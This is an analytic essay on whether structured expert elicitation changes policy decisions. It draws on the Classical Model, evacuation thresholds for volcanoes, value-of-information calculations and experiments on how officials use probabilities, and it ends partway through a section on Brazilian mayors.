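# Does Structured Expert Judgment Change Decisions?

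## What structured expert judgment is and how to tell whether it changed a decision

Structured expert judgment, or expert elicitation, is a set of formal procedures for asking specialists for probabilities and combining their answers. Governments and companies use it when they must act on a quantity that nobody has measured. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) call the toxicity of a new substance in humans a good target for it because scientists could measure that toxicity in theory but not in practice.

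Formal methods of this kind began in systems theory and decision analysis in the middle of the twentieth century (Knol and colleagues, 2010), and the nuclear industry developed much of their present form. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented how it had questioned experts for a study of reactor safety and opened the process to scientific review. The experts disagreed widely, which left two problems that researchers still work on: how to check one expert's estimate and how to combine several.

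Proponents describe elicitation as support for decisions, but an elicited number can support a decision without changing it. It is harder to tell whether anyone acted differently because of the number.

There is a strong case for expressing probabilities in numbers rather than words. Executive committee members of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board once gave the probabilities they attached to words such as "likely" and "not likely". The lowest probability they called "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude, and some members' range for "likely" overlapped with others' range for "not likely". Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many elicitations, describes this in the slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*.

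Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, insists that elicitation is not a cheap alternative to research, and reserves it for cases where knowledge will remain insufficient for a timely decision even after experts have used the best available research. The slides add that somebody must have predictive expertise, not just extensive knowledge. Morgan is more doubtful that such people exist when an outcome depends more on how individuals and societies behave. Colson and Cooke add that quantifying an uncertainty may not be worth the effort if it hardly affects the final decision.

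Even where the conditions hold, most advice still reaches decision-makers without a protocol. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that informal methods remain more common, although structured ones are spreading.

### One elicitation from start to finish

The St. Lawrence Seaway, a system of locks and canals, lets ocean ships into the Great Lakes, and the ships carry invasive species. The savings on transport are easy to price. The damage to fishing and water supply is not, because nobody can observe the Great Lakes as they would be without the Seaway. In 2012 J. D. Rothlisberger and colleagues published an attempt to estimate it by elicitation, with money from two US agencies. Colson and Cooke use the study to illustrate the Classical Model, a protocol that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. (Cooke is one of its inventors,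 so these are not neutral witnesses to its merits.)

The researchers searched the literature and asked senior scientists for names, and nine people took part. Hanea and colleagues report that current advice is to use four to ten experts. They also report that credentials and peer recommendations do not predict who will judge uncertainty well, but analysts have little else to go on when they choose whom to invite.

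Analysts normally train the panel next, often with practice questions, mainly to reduce overconfidence. Morgan's slides summarize 21 studies with over 10,000 questions, in which people consistently gave ranges that were too narrow. But Hanea and colleagues know of no formal study, apart from some work on undergraduates, that proves the effect of this training in structured protocols.

An expert in the Classical Model usually gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each unknown quantity. The range between the outer two should contain the true value nine times in ten. The Great Lakes panel answered 41 questions of real interest, including what fish catches and angling would have been in 2006 if the Seaway had never opened. It also answered 13 seed questions, which are test questions whose answers the experts did not know but the analysts knew or would soon learn. Two federal agencies later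 published the true 2006 figures for the seed questions.

Seed questions make it possible to score experts. If an expert answers ten of them, about one true value should fall outside the expert's ranges. Three misses could be bad luck, since a perfectly calibrated expert would miss at least three 7 percent of the time. The chance of at least four misses is 1 percent, and the chance of at least five is 0.2 percent. The calibration score is a similar probability, from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

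The full version sorts the true values into four bins: below the expert's 5th percentile, between the 5th and 50th, between the 50th and 95th, and above the 95th. For an accurate expert, the shares of true values in these bins should approach 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. With M questions, observed shares s and expected shares p, the analyst computes 2M × Σ s ln(s/p), then uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the chance that an accurate expert would have a mismatch at least that large.

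The score is only a rough measure. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that with ten questions nobody can score above 0.83, because ten answers cannot split into exactly those shares. They also construct two experts who give identical ranges, one of whom places four medians exactly on the true value. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, purely because of how the bins work. They advise using a cutoff such as 0.05 to separate good scores from bad and ignoring small differences.

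An expert can be well calibrated but give ranges too wide to be useful. The information score guards against this by measuring how concentrated an expert's answers are compared with a flat spread over the whole plausible range. On a percentage scale, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives a weight of zero to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. Calibration affects the weight much more than information does, because calibration scores vary between experts by orders of magnitude while information scores vary by a factor of about three. On the Great Lakes panel, the expert with the highest information score had a calibration score of around one in a billion and got no weight. Only two of the nine experts got any weight, roughly 65 and 35 percent.

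Pooling then takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions. The weighted pool scored 0.93 for calibration on the seed questions, while a plain average of all nine experts scored 0.044. But the two pools gave similar median estimates, so an official who cared only about the central figure would have learned much the same from either. The main difference was that the plain average gave wider ranges, by 34 percent on average.

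The last step was to report the results. The median loss was about $138 million a year, most of it to sport fishing, where the experts also saw a 5 percent chance of losses above $800 million. Closing the Seaway to ocean ships would have taken 49 years to pay for itself, and milder measures such as exchanging ballast water at sea would have paid back sooner. Colson and Cooke chose this study as their example of policy relevance and conclude that the estimates allow "a more robust discussion" of policy, but they name no rule or budget that the estimates changed.

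Specialists in the Classical Model call the pooled distribution a "decision maker", meaning a virtual expert. Hanea and Nane explain that the real decision-maker "would adopt" this distribution. The shared name obscures the question of whether real decision-makers do adopt it, which cannot be determined from scores on seed questions.

### How the main protocols differ

The protocols differ mainly in whether experts may influence one another. In the Classical Model, experts may clear up ambiguities beforehand, but they answer alone and the analyst combines the answers by formula. In Delphi, one of the earliest formal methods, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds, in the hope of converging. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) combines elements of both. Experts estimate privately, discuss their estimates without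 having to agree, and estimate privately again. The analyst then pools the second set with equal or performance-based weights.

The SSHAC process, named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee that wrote it, is the US nuclear sector's procedure for expert hazard assessment. It is graded, so more consequential hazards call for more elaborate studies. Those who run an assessment are asked to represent the range of technically defensible views, and they do not score experts on seed questions, so the assessment's authority rests on the documented process.

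Each design has a known weakness. Discussion can bring out evidence that one expert missed, but a few forceful people can distort a group's judgment, so *Expert judgements about RDD and the future of nuclear energy* favors individual interviews over Delphi. Performance weights need seed questions that resemble the real ones, and good ones are hard to find. Morgan often prefers not to pool judgments, arguing in the slides that if experts hold different models of the underlying science, the average may represent nobody's judgment and a decision-maker learns more from seeing the spread.

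Experiments have not settled which protocol is best. Hanea and colleagues know of no well-powered comparison of the leading protocols, and *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that almost every choice of method had little empirical support.

### What counts as changing a decision

Scholars of research utilization have debated what it means for officials to "use" a finding since the 1970s. Carol Weiss's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) distinguishes seven meanings of the term. Three kinds of use matter most here. Use is instrumental when the finding directly changes which action someone takes, conceptual when it changes how decision-makers see the problem without a traceable change of action, and symbolic when they cite it to justify a choice they made on other grounds.

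The $138 million Great Lakes figure could be used in any of the three ways. The use would be instrumental if a regulator ordered ballast exchange because of the figure, conceptual if officials only began to count lost fishing as a cost of shipping, and symbolic if an agency had already settled on its rule and then put the figure in the press release.

Weiss thought direct influence was rare because it requires "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) largely agrees, and warns that the categories are hard to tell apart in practice. *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research* (Amara, Ouimet and Landry, 2004), a survey of 833 government officials, found all three kinds of use occurring together.

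A cleaner test is to ask what the decision owner, the person or body with authority to act, would have done without the elicitation. If the owner would have taken the same action at the same time with the same safeguards, the elicitation did not change the decision, however often the paperwork cites it. An elicitation that fails this test can still be useful. *Experiences of structured elicitation* argues that a transparent procedure makes decisions more accountable, and this benefit remains even if the action doesn't change.

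Testing whether a formal elicitation changed a decision is hard because, without one, officials would usually have phoned some of the same scientists. The protocol's effect is only the difference between its estimate and the one those calls would have produced. The information has value for the decision only if the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold, the level of risk at which the preferred action switches.

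The other complication is that symbolic use can have real effects. Boswell, in a University of Edinburgh blog post, complains that the instrumental view overlooks how knowledge serves politicians as a symbolic resource. If an agency could not have defended its preferred rule without a panel's figure, the figure made the rule possible, even if it persuaded nobody inside the agency. The counterfactual test rightly counts that as influence.

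### Traces, from strongest to weakest

Nobody can observe what officials would have decided without the expert judgment, so its effect has to be inferred from the available evidence. The best evidence is a rule, adopted in advance, that converts the number into an action. The National Research Council gives the example of the census, where a formula uses the population count to allocate seats in Congress. With a rule like that, an observer can substitute the number officials would otherwise have used and see whether the action changes. The Council regards such cases as exceptions.

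The next best evidence is a reversal, in which an authority has announced or begun one course of action and switches after the panel reports. The timing suggests that the panel influenced the decision, but new data or political pressure may have arrived in the same week, so evaluators need to check what else changed.

A decision record that gives reasons is weaker evidence, because officials write reasons partly to defend their choices. Researchers writing for the William T. Grant Foundation coded 6,684 uses of research evidence in congressional documents on childhood obesity from 2000 to 2014. Where the evidence came before the conclusion, they inferred conceptual use. Where the conclusion came first, they suspected that the evidence was there to back it. They classed 68 percent of uses as conceptual, 13 percent as instrumental and 12 percent as tactical, their term for justifying existing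 preferences. The order is a thin basis for inferring motive, since a skilled drafter can put the evidence first even when the decision came first. Of the uses they classed as conceptual, 73 percent were attempts to persuade other policymakers.

Testimony given after a decision is the weakest evidence that expert judgment changed it. Officials may not know what influenced them, and the National Research Council doubts that they can make sharp distinctions when explaining how they used knowledge. Analysts have a stake in whether their work mattered. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call the Classical Model "a key decision-support procedure" during the long eruption on Montserrat. This is informed testimony, but it comes from the method's developers and needs records to support it.

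### Accuracy is a separate question

Most research on elicitation evaluates the quality of the numbers. Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies, in which only 87 of about 320 experts reached a calibration score above 0.05. Performance-weighted pools beat equal-weighted ones on the combined score in 31 of the 33 studies. When analysts computed the weights from some seed questions and tested them on the rest, performance weighting still scored higher in 26. Tests against the quantities people wanted to know are almost nonexistent, because the true values seldom become known.

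None of this shows that a panel influenced a decision, since officials can ignore a well-calibrated panel or follow a bad one. Hanea and Nane write that the ultimate proof that better scores matter would be to feed the rival pooled judgments into the decisions they served and find that the decisions differ. They say this does not seem possible with the existing studies, but hope that future ones will follow up.

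Evidence of influence therefore has to come from other sources, each with its own limits. Researchers can show officials different numbers for the same problem in experiments, which supplies the missing counterfactual, but usually nothing is at stake. Case records such as minutes, regulations and licensing files document real choices made under pressure, but only one history at a time. Surveys and document counts can show how common a kind of use is, but they reveal little about any single decision. Landry, in *Climbing the Ladder*, also criticizes several of the standard scales for relying on what people perceive rather than what they observably do.

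## When a probability can change a choice

Suppose officials can pay C to protect people from a disaster that would otherwise cost L. If the probability of the disaster is P, leaving people unprotected costs P × L on average, so protection is cheaper when P is greater than C/L. This is the cost-loss rule, and C/L is the decision threshold. If closing a flood barrier costs €1 million in lost shipping and a flood would otherwise do €50 million of damage, officials should close it when the chance of a flood exceeds 2 percent.

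The rule assumes that protection works completely and that officials care about average cost. Both assumptions are disputable, but the rule shows which inputs an elicitation can provide. Experts usually estimate P, though they can also estimate L, as the Great Lakes panel did.

### A threshold for evacuating Vesuvius

Deciding whether to evacuate a city near a volcano is hard because a false alarm is expensive, while the loss from an eruption is mostly human lives. In *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, Marzocchi and Woo (2007) observed that a few individuals usually make this decision subjectively, with little quantitative support. They proposed setting the rules for evacuation while the volcano is quiet, so that others can examine them before anyone is under pressure, and illustrated the idea with MESIMEX, a simulated emergency at Vesuvius.

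The derivation is short. If N people leave and each loses R on average, the evacuation costs N × R. If an eruption follows, the evacuation saves N × E × V, where V is the value that authorities place on saving one life and E is the share of evacuees who owe their lives to the call. Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, made that share the center of the criterion. N cancels, which leaves:

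C/L = (R/V) / E

A town and a city with the same R, V and E therefore have the same threshold.

In *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, Marzocchi and Woo (2009) estimated R for Vesuvius, the loss per person from three months away from home, at about €8,000. They based V, the value of a life, on a scheme called VesuVia, which offered families €30,000 to move out of the red zone, the area that officials plan to evacuate before an eruption. For a family of 3.5 people, that is about €8,600 each. They estimated that a long-term resident had about a 1 percent chance of dying in an eruption over 40 years. Paying €8,600 to remove that risk implies a value of €860,000 per life, and they used €800,000 as a minimum.

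An evacuation benefits only the people the eruption would otherwise have killed, and most evacuees would have survived anyway. Simulations suggested that pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas and ash, would cover 10 to 20 percent of the surrounding area. Another 10 to 20 percent of residents might still be at home when the flows came. Marzocchi and Woo therefore set E at about 10 percent. R/V is 0.01, so the threshold is 0.01/0.10, or 10 percent. For 100,000 people, the evacuation would cost €800 million and, if the eruption came, would save 10,000 lives valued at €8 billion.

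Ten percent is a low level of confidence for a scientist, but residents may find even a 5 percent chance of an eruption intolerable. Marzocchi and Woo argue that a volcanologist who waits for near certainty avoids blame for a false alarm but leaves the people at risk in greater danger.

The 10 percent figure depends on uncertain assumptions, however. VesuVia shows what an Italian authority would pay, which may differ from what residents think their safety is worth. The implied value of life also depends on the estimated 1 percent chance of death, which comes partly from a count of three large eruptions in 2,000 years. If the true chance were half as large, the same offer would imply a value of life twice as high, and the evacuation threshold would fall to about 5 percent. Marzocchi and Woo wrote that Italy's civil protection authorities might need to revise many of the parameters substantially.

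A threshold also applies only to a particular event. At Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic depression near Naples, nobody knows where the next vent will open. Marzocchi and Woo divided the area into one-kilometer squares and asked how likely a flow was to reach each square within a month. Evacuation would save everyone in a square that a flow reaches, so E is about 1 and the threshold drops to 1 percent. An expert's estimate of 5 percent therefore supports evacuation if it refers to a flow through a particular square, but not if it refers only to an eruption.

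The time window matters in the same way. *Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios* (Tadini, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives the chance of an eruption within six hours as an example of what officials may need to know. That figure would help them decide whether an evacuation can wait until morning, but it would understate the case for a three-month evacuation.

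### What an elicitation is worth

Once officials have a threshold, they can estimate an elicitation's value before running it. Decision analysts call this the value of information, which is how much learning something before choosing improves the expected outcome. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites 1959 work by Schlaifer for the usual version, which measures the gain in money.

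Suppose evacuating a town below a volcano costs €20 million, and an eruption that catches people at home would cost €400 million. Evacuation is then worth its cost if the chance of an eruption is above 5 percent. Officials phone a few scientists and put the chance at 4 percent, so they leave everyone at home, with an expected loss of €16 million (4 percent of €400 million).

Officials could convene a panel first. Suppose they think it has an 80 percent chance of returning 2 percent and a 20 percent chance of returning 12 percent. (The average must equal their own estimate of 4 percent, because if they expected a higher average from the panel, they should already have raised their estimate.) If the panel returns 2 percent, people stay at home and the expected loss is €8 million. If it returns 12 percent, officials pay €20 million to evacuate rather than accept an expected loss of €48 million.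 The overall expected loss is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 20, or €10.4 million, compared with €16 million without the panel. The panel is therefore worth €5.6 million, all of it from the one case in five where officials change their minds.

Suppose the panel will estimate either 3.8 or 4.8 percent, with the same chances as before. Both are below 5 percent, so people stay at home either way. The expected loss remains €16 million, and the panel is worth nothing, however careful its protocol. Stanford's teaching slide *Value-of-Information* gives the general principle that information has no value if you will not change your decision.

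A panel is therefore most likely to matter when the starting estimate is close to the threshold. In the invented town, even a panel that could predict with certainty whether the volcano would erupt would be worth €19 million at a starting estimate of 5 percent and €1.9 million at 0.5 percent.

For a quiet Campi Flegrei, Marzocchi and Woo put the monthly chance of unrest at 0.8 percent, the chance that rising magma is the cause at 20 percent, and the chance that the magma then reaches the surface at 50 percent. Multiplied together, these give a 0.08 percent chance of eruption per month. No square could reach the 1 percent threshold even if an eruption were sure to hit it, and an elicitation that doubled any of the three numbers would not change that. Once unrest begins, only the last two chances apply, and the chance of eruption rises to 10 percent. Experts' views on where the vent will open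 could then determine who has to leave.

The Stanford slide also notes that free information cannot make you worse off. This is true on average if you interpret the information correctly, but officials who trust a poorly calibrated panel can make worse decisions than they would have made without it. Suppose the invented town's panel returns 2 percent or 12 percent essentially at random, and the true chance is 4 percent either way. Officials who believe the panel will evacuate one time in five without good reason, and their expected loss will rise from €16 million to €16.8 million.

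Information is also worth less if it comes late. If the time the panel takes leaves a quarter of the residents unable to get out, evacuating after the panel answers 12 percent costs €20 million plus an expected €12 million in losses. The panel's value falls from €5.6 million to €3.2 million, before counting the chance that the volcano erupts during the discussion. Marzocchi and Woo derived a similar rule for officials who are already above the threshold and want to wait for the next volcano bulletin. If the danger is as likely to fall as to rise, and the threshold is 10 percent, they should evacuate now if waiting would strand more than an extra 10 percent of the population. Around Naples, where traffic could block the roads, a delay of a day or two might strand that many.

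Most crises have more than one threshold, because cheap precautions are worth taking at low probabilities. Marzocchi and Woo mention precautions such as putting emergency services on alert and commandeering buses. If preparations in the invented town cost €1 million and would reduce the loss from an eruption by €40 million, they are worth the money when the probability of an eruption is above 2.5 percent. A panel estimate of 2 percent would then save officials the cost of the preparations but would not affect the decision about evacuation.

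### Mean, median or upper percentile

Experts on a panel usually give different probabilities, so somebody has to choose which figure to compare with the threshold. Suppose five experts in the invented town answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 percent. The mean is 6 percent, so officials should evacuate, but the median is 3 percent, so they should not. If performance weighting gives the fifth expert no weight and the others equal weight, the mean falls to 2.5 percent. An analyst could pick any of these three figures without misreporting what the experts said.

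Theory favors the mean in this case. Howard (1988) argued in *Uncertainty about Probability* that logical consistency requires using the mean for a single occurrence when no further information is coming. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected loss from staying put is the average of the five expected losses, or €24 million, which is more than the cost of evacuating. The median would be the same whether the fifth expert had said 5 percent or 90 percent, so it ignores how high the highest estimate is, which officials ought to worry about.

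So narrowing a range need not change a decision. If officials must act today, a panel that puts the chance of eruption between 1 and 7 percent gives the same advice as one that puts it between 3.5 and 4.5 percent, as long as both have a mean of 4 percent. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* disputes official guidance that urges analysts to describe their uncertainty about probabilities, arguing that doing so often has zero value of information. The range does matter when officials can still learn more before acting, because a wide range means that another study could move the estimate across the threshold.

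The width of the uncertainty range also matters when the decision rule depends on it. Engineers who design nuclear plants for earthquakes use the mean or the 84th percentile of the estimated hazard, so a wider range leads to a more expensive plant or a harder safety case. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory both assessed earthquake hazard at plants in the central and eastern United States. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, report that the medians at a given site were broadly similar, but Livermore's means were much higher because its ranges were wider. The SSHAC process was a response to this difference.

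Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared thirty such assessments, about half of which followed the SSHAC process. In most of them, the 84th percentile of ground shaking is between 35 and 80 percent above the median. In Livermore's assessment of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, it is roughly 2.5 to 3.3 times the median. This wider range would hardly have affected a plant designed for the median, but it would have changed the design of one built for the 84th percentile. The better-documented grades of the SSHAC process did not produce clearly narrower ranges, although the widths varied somewhat less between studies.

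Choosing a percentile can also involve an unstated judgment about how much a life is worth. Auckland, New Zealand, sits on a volcanic field where a vent could open in many places, and its contingency plan calls for evacuating everyone within five kilometers of the area where scientists expect the vent. The plan does not specify how to draw that area. In *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, Wild, Bebbington and colleagues (2023) drew it in two ways for a simulated crisis and calculated the value of life that would justify each evacuation zone. That value was NZ$3.3 million per life using the 50th percentile of the vent estimate and NZ$113 million using the 95th. Whoever picks the percentile is therefore making a policy choice, probably without realizing it.

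### Deciding without a stated threshold

If an authority has not stated its threshold, nobody can tell whether a panel influenced it. Suppose the invented town's officials evacuate after a panel gives a probability of 6 percent. If their threshold was 5 percent, the panel changed the decision, because they would not have evacuated on the 4 percent estimate from their phone calls. If their threshold was 3 percent, they would have evacuated anyway. The evacuation shows only that their threshold was below 6 percent. Officials could later give either account in good faith, and nobody could use the record to show that they were wrong.

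In 1976, for example, scientists disagreed publicly about whether unrest at La Soufrière on Guadeloupe would lead to a major eruption. Sparks and Aspinall report in *Volcanic Activity* that the authorities wanted to incur no public risk, because an eruption on Martinique had destroyed the town of Saint-Pierre in 1902. The crisis threatened over 70,000 people, and the authorities accepted the more cautious advice. The evacuation lasted three months and cost several hundred million dollars, and no magmatic eruption followed. If the authorities meant "no public risk" literally, any probability above zero would have led them to evacuate. A formal expert panel would then have been useful only for the record, whether it estimated 1 percent or 40 percent. If they would have accepted some risk, a panel might have kept people at home, but nobody wrote down how low the probability needed to be.

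Some authorities publish their thresholds, so a panel's influence on their decisions can be tested. New Zealand's volcanologists work under stated risk limits for fieldwork, and US regulators set a probability below which the planners of the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository could leave an event out of their safety case.

### Objections to the rule

The most obvious objection is that people disagree about the losses. Wild and colleagues calculated four thresholds for Auckland, ranging from about 0.3 percent to 2 percent, depending on whether evacuees stay away for one month or three and whether a life is valued at NZ$1.8 million or NZ$4.46 million. A 1 percent chance of death is above three of the thresholds, which would justify evacuating, and below the fourth. Wild and colleagues also list losses with no obvious price, such as mental strain and the loss of community. After the 1991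 Pinatubo evacuation in the Philippines, measles broke out in one of the evacuation centers. Closing Auckland's port would have effects well beyond the city, but counting the closure as a cost of evacuation would raise the threshold for people who live near the port, which seems unfair.

Disagreement about values is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single correct threshold, but less so for someone asking whether an elicitation could matter. At a 5 percent chance of death, all four Auckland thresholds call for evacuation, and at 0.1 percent none of them do, so the disagreement makes no difference. It matters between those probabilities, where further debate about the value of life may be more useful than another panel of volcanologists.

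Wild and colleagues also report the Kantian objection that putting a price on a life is incompatible with human dignity. The usual reply is that every evacuation plan, including Auckland's, implies a price whether or not anyone calculates it. I find this a persuasive reason to calculate the price, but a Kantian can accept that a plan implies one and still deny that officials should base their decisions on it.

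Officials are also held responsible for more than the expected loss. A false alarm can damage scientists' credibility, and the formula can include some of that damage. If an evacuation with no eruption would do €10 million of damage to public trust in the invented town, the threshold rises from 5 percent to about 7.3 percent. The panel's 12 percent answer would still lead to evacuation, but a 6 percent answer no longer would. The formula can also include aversion to mass death, if authorities place a higher value on each life when many people could die at once. N then no longer cancels out, so a city gets a lower threshold than a village.

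Personal blame is harder to include. An official who expects to lose their job over a false alarm, but not over an eruption that nobody could have foreseen, has a private threshold well above the published one. If the elicited probability falls between the two, the official will leave people at home even though it exceeds the published threshold. Marzocchi and Woo hope that a documented procedure would help, because it would give officials an audit trail to show a later inquiry. If so, an elicitation could change a decision by making it safer for officials to act on a probability they already believed.

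The formula is hardest to apply to conceptual use because it only measures the value of switching between options that somebody has already listed. While discussing the probabilities, a panel might point out that frail residents are more likely to die in an eruption and should leave earlier, as Marzocchi and Woo suggest. If officials had considered only a full evacuation, this gives them a new option whose value was not in any calculation they made before the panel met. An analyst can add the option afterwards and calculate its value, but only with a record of the options officials were considering beforehand. This method will also miss any idea that affects a different decision years later.

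## Experiments on how officials respond to evidence and probabilities

Under the cost-loss rule, officials should act when the probability of harm exceeds their threshold. But they may misread the probability, give it little weight, or accept it and still do nothing. Researchers have studied these failures by giving officials different information and comparing their responses, and by tracking what governments did with evidence they already had.

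### Numbers instead of words

US intelligence agencies have long preferred to describe likelihood in words. In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to do so. A common worry is that a number looks more scientific than the judgment behind it, and so encourages leaders to take risks on thin evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether this worry was justified with 407 national security officials at two military colleges, most of them US officers around the rank of colonel.

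The main group, 208 officials at the National War College, read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. In the hostage case, ISIS was holding three American aid workers in a Syrian compound. Some officials, chosen at random, read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive. The others read that the chances were 65 and 80 percent. All rated their support for the raid, and for waiting to learn more, on seven-point scales. The experimenters also varied the odds, and officials generally supported the operations when the odds were good and opposed them when they were bad.

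Percentages did not make these officials more willing to act. Average support was 0.10 points lower with numbers than with words, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of the nine combinations of scenario and odds, only the hostage rescue with middling odds showed a significant drop, and one such result in nine could be due to chance. But the same case produced a clear effect among 199 students at Air University, where average support was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. A much larger sample of the American public also became more cautious when given numbers.

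Friedman and colleagues conclude that numerical probabilities make decision-makers more cautious, though their evidence for officials comes mostly from one scenario. At Air University, average support for the raid was above the midpoint of the scale in both groups, so the typical officer in each favored the raid.

It is also unclear why the numbers had this effect. Friedman and colleagues ask whether officials were weighing the risks more carefully or were just reluctant to rely on numbers. A simpler possibility is that the two versions conveyed different odds. The numerical version gave a 35 percent chance of hurting civilians, while the verbal version called this "unlikely". An older review of how people interpret such words, which Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, puts "unlikely" at 16 percent, "likely" at 69 percent and "very likely" at 85 percent. On those readings,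 the verbal version implied a 59 percent chance of saving the hostages, compared with 52 percent in the numerical version. However, officials also saw a scale of the permitted terms, which may have brought their readings closer to the intended figures. If this explanation is right, the numbers changed opinions by correcting an overly optimistic reading, which is a good reason to use them.

In a second experiment, the War College group judged how likely 35 statements were to be true, including one about whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The average squared error was 14 percent larger for officials who answered in percentages than for those who chose from seven verbal categories. Those who used percentages gave more extreme answers, and their confident answers were wrong too often. The gap in error was 6 to 11 percent when words were converted to numbers in other ways, and it was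 not significant among the better half of the officials.

This gives some support for asking selected and trained people to estimate probabilities. The training may not need to be long. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. However, the study measured how well officials judge uncertainty, and judging it better may not change their decisions.

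### Reading a volcanic forecast

A percentage is clearer than a word, but people can still disagree about whether it is large. In 2007 and 2008, New Zealand's Exercise Ruaumoko rehearsed the response to an imaginary eruption under Auckland. One science bulletin gave a 25 to 50 percent chance of an eruption in a particular zone within 24 hours, and a 75 to 90 percent chance within 48 hours. Doyle, Johnston and colleagues (2011), in *The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events*, report from conversations with participants that one person would consider a 50 percent chance low, while another would consider it high enough to require immediate action.

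The difference matters for decisions as well as wording. If one in ten people who stayed in the zone would have died in the eruption, a resident's chance of dying within a day would have been 2.5 to 5 percent, above all four evacuation thresholds that Wild and colleagues calculated for Auckland. Anyone who called the risk low either had a much higher threshold or had not thought in terms of one. A better elicitation would not have helped that person unless somebody also explained what the number implied.

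Doyle and colleagues also surveyed scientists and non-scientists, and found that the two groups translated verbal probabilities into different numbers. A preliminary result suggests that people given a forecast for several days may think the event is more likely toward the end of the period. An official who thinks this might delay an evacuation that the forecast would justify starting today. Doyle, McClure and colleagues point out in *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions* that readers may also disagree about how much weight political and economic considerations deserve.

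Scientists have trouble with wording too. Donovan, Eiser and Sparks (2017), in *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*, surveyed staff at volcano observatories about the chance of a major eruption at their own volcano within 3, 30 and 300 years. The survey used several formats, including a verbal scale, "1 chance in" some number, and the time within which an eruption was at least 50 percent likely. Of 70 respondents, 71 percent gave answers that were inconsistent in some way, and some were uncomfortable giving any number. The survey was informal and had no facilitator to catch contradictions, so it probably overstates how inconsistent a structured panel would be. But it suggests that two offices could get different probabilities from the same scientist by asking in different ways.

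### Good news and wide ranges

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied how much people revise their estimates when they see new evidence. They surveyed participants, including government officials, development bank staff and researchers, at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Of 526 eligible attendees, 162 completed the survey, which enumerators had to fit into the breaks. Each respondent assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a development program, saw new results, and then assigned probabilities again. The experimenters randomly varied the results and the width of their confidence intervals.

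The benchmark was Bayes' rule. If a person's starting estimate has variance v₀² and a new result has variance v², the person should move a fraction k of the way toward the result:

k = v₀² / (v₀² + v²)

Suppose an official expects a program to raise school attendance by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and then sees a study reporting 6 points. If the study's standard error is also 2, the weight k on the study's result is 0.5 and the new estimate should be 4 points. If the standard error is 4, k is 0.2 and the estimate should rise only to 2.8.

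Participants changed their beliefs more when the results were better than they expected, and they responded too little to the width of the interval. Vivalt and Coville calculate that these two biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would, with uncertainty ranges 31 percent too narrow. Officials and researchers had similar biases, but officials began with higher expectations and more certainty, despite knowing the programs less well.

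Insensitivity to the width of an uncertainty range matters for elicitation because a protocol's main product may be a better range. An official who ignores width would notice little difference between the weighted and plain averages in the Great Lakes study, and might not see when further research was worth the wait. Participants responded somewhat more appropriately to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. Expert panels have no sample size in that sense, so analysts can't simply present elicited ranges the same way.

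Brazilian officials showed a similar weakness in weighing large studies against small ones. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) offered 764 of them, mostly mayors, the chance to buy the results of trials of early childhood programs. On average, the officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 for the results, and about three-quarters changed their beliefs afterwards. One trial, from Colombia, had 10.9 times as many participants as another, from Jamaica. Under some simplifying assumptions, officials should have given the Colombian trial 10.9 times as much weight, relative to their prior beliefs, as the Jamaican one. They gave it 1.8 times as much. Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favored good news, but their estimate for large studies was imprecise.

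### Mayors who heard the evidence

Because changing a belief in an experiment is easier than changing what a government does, Hjort and colleagues ran a second trial at a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. An instructor presented trials showing that the letters raise compliance and handed out a summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

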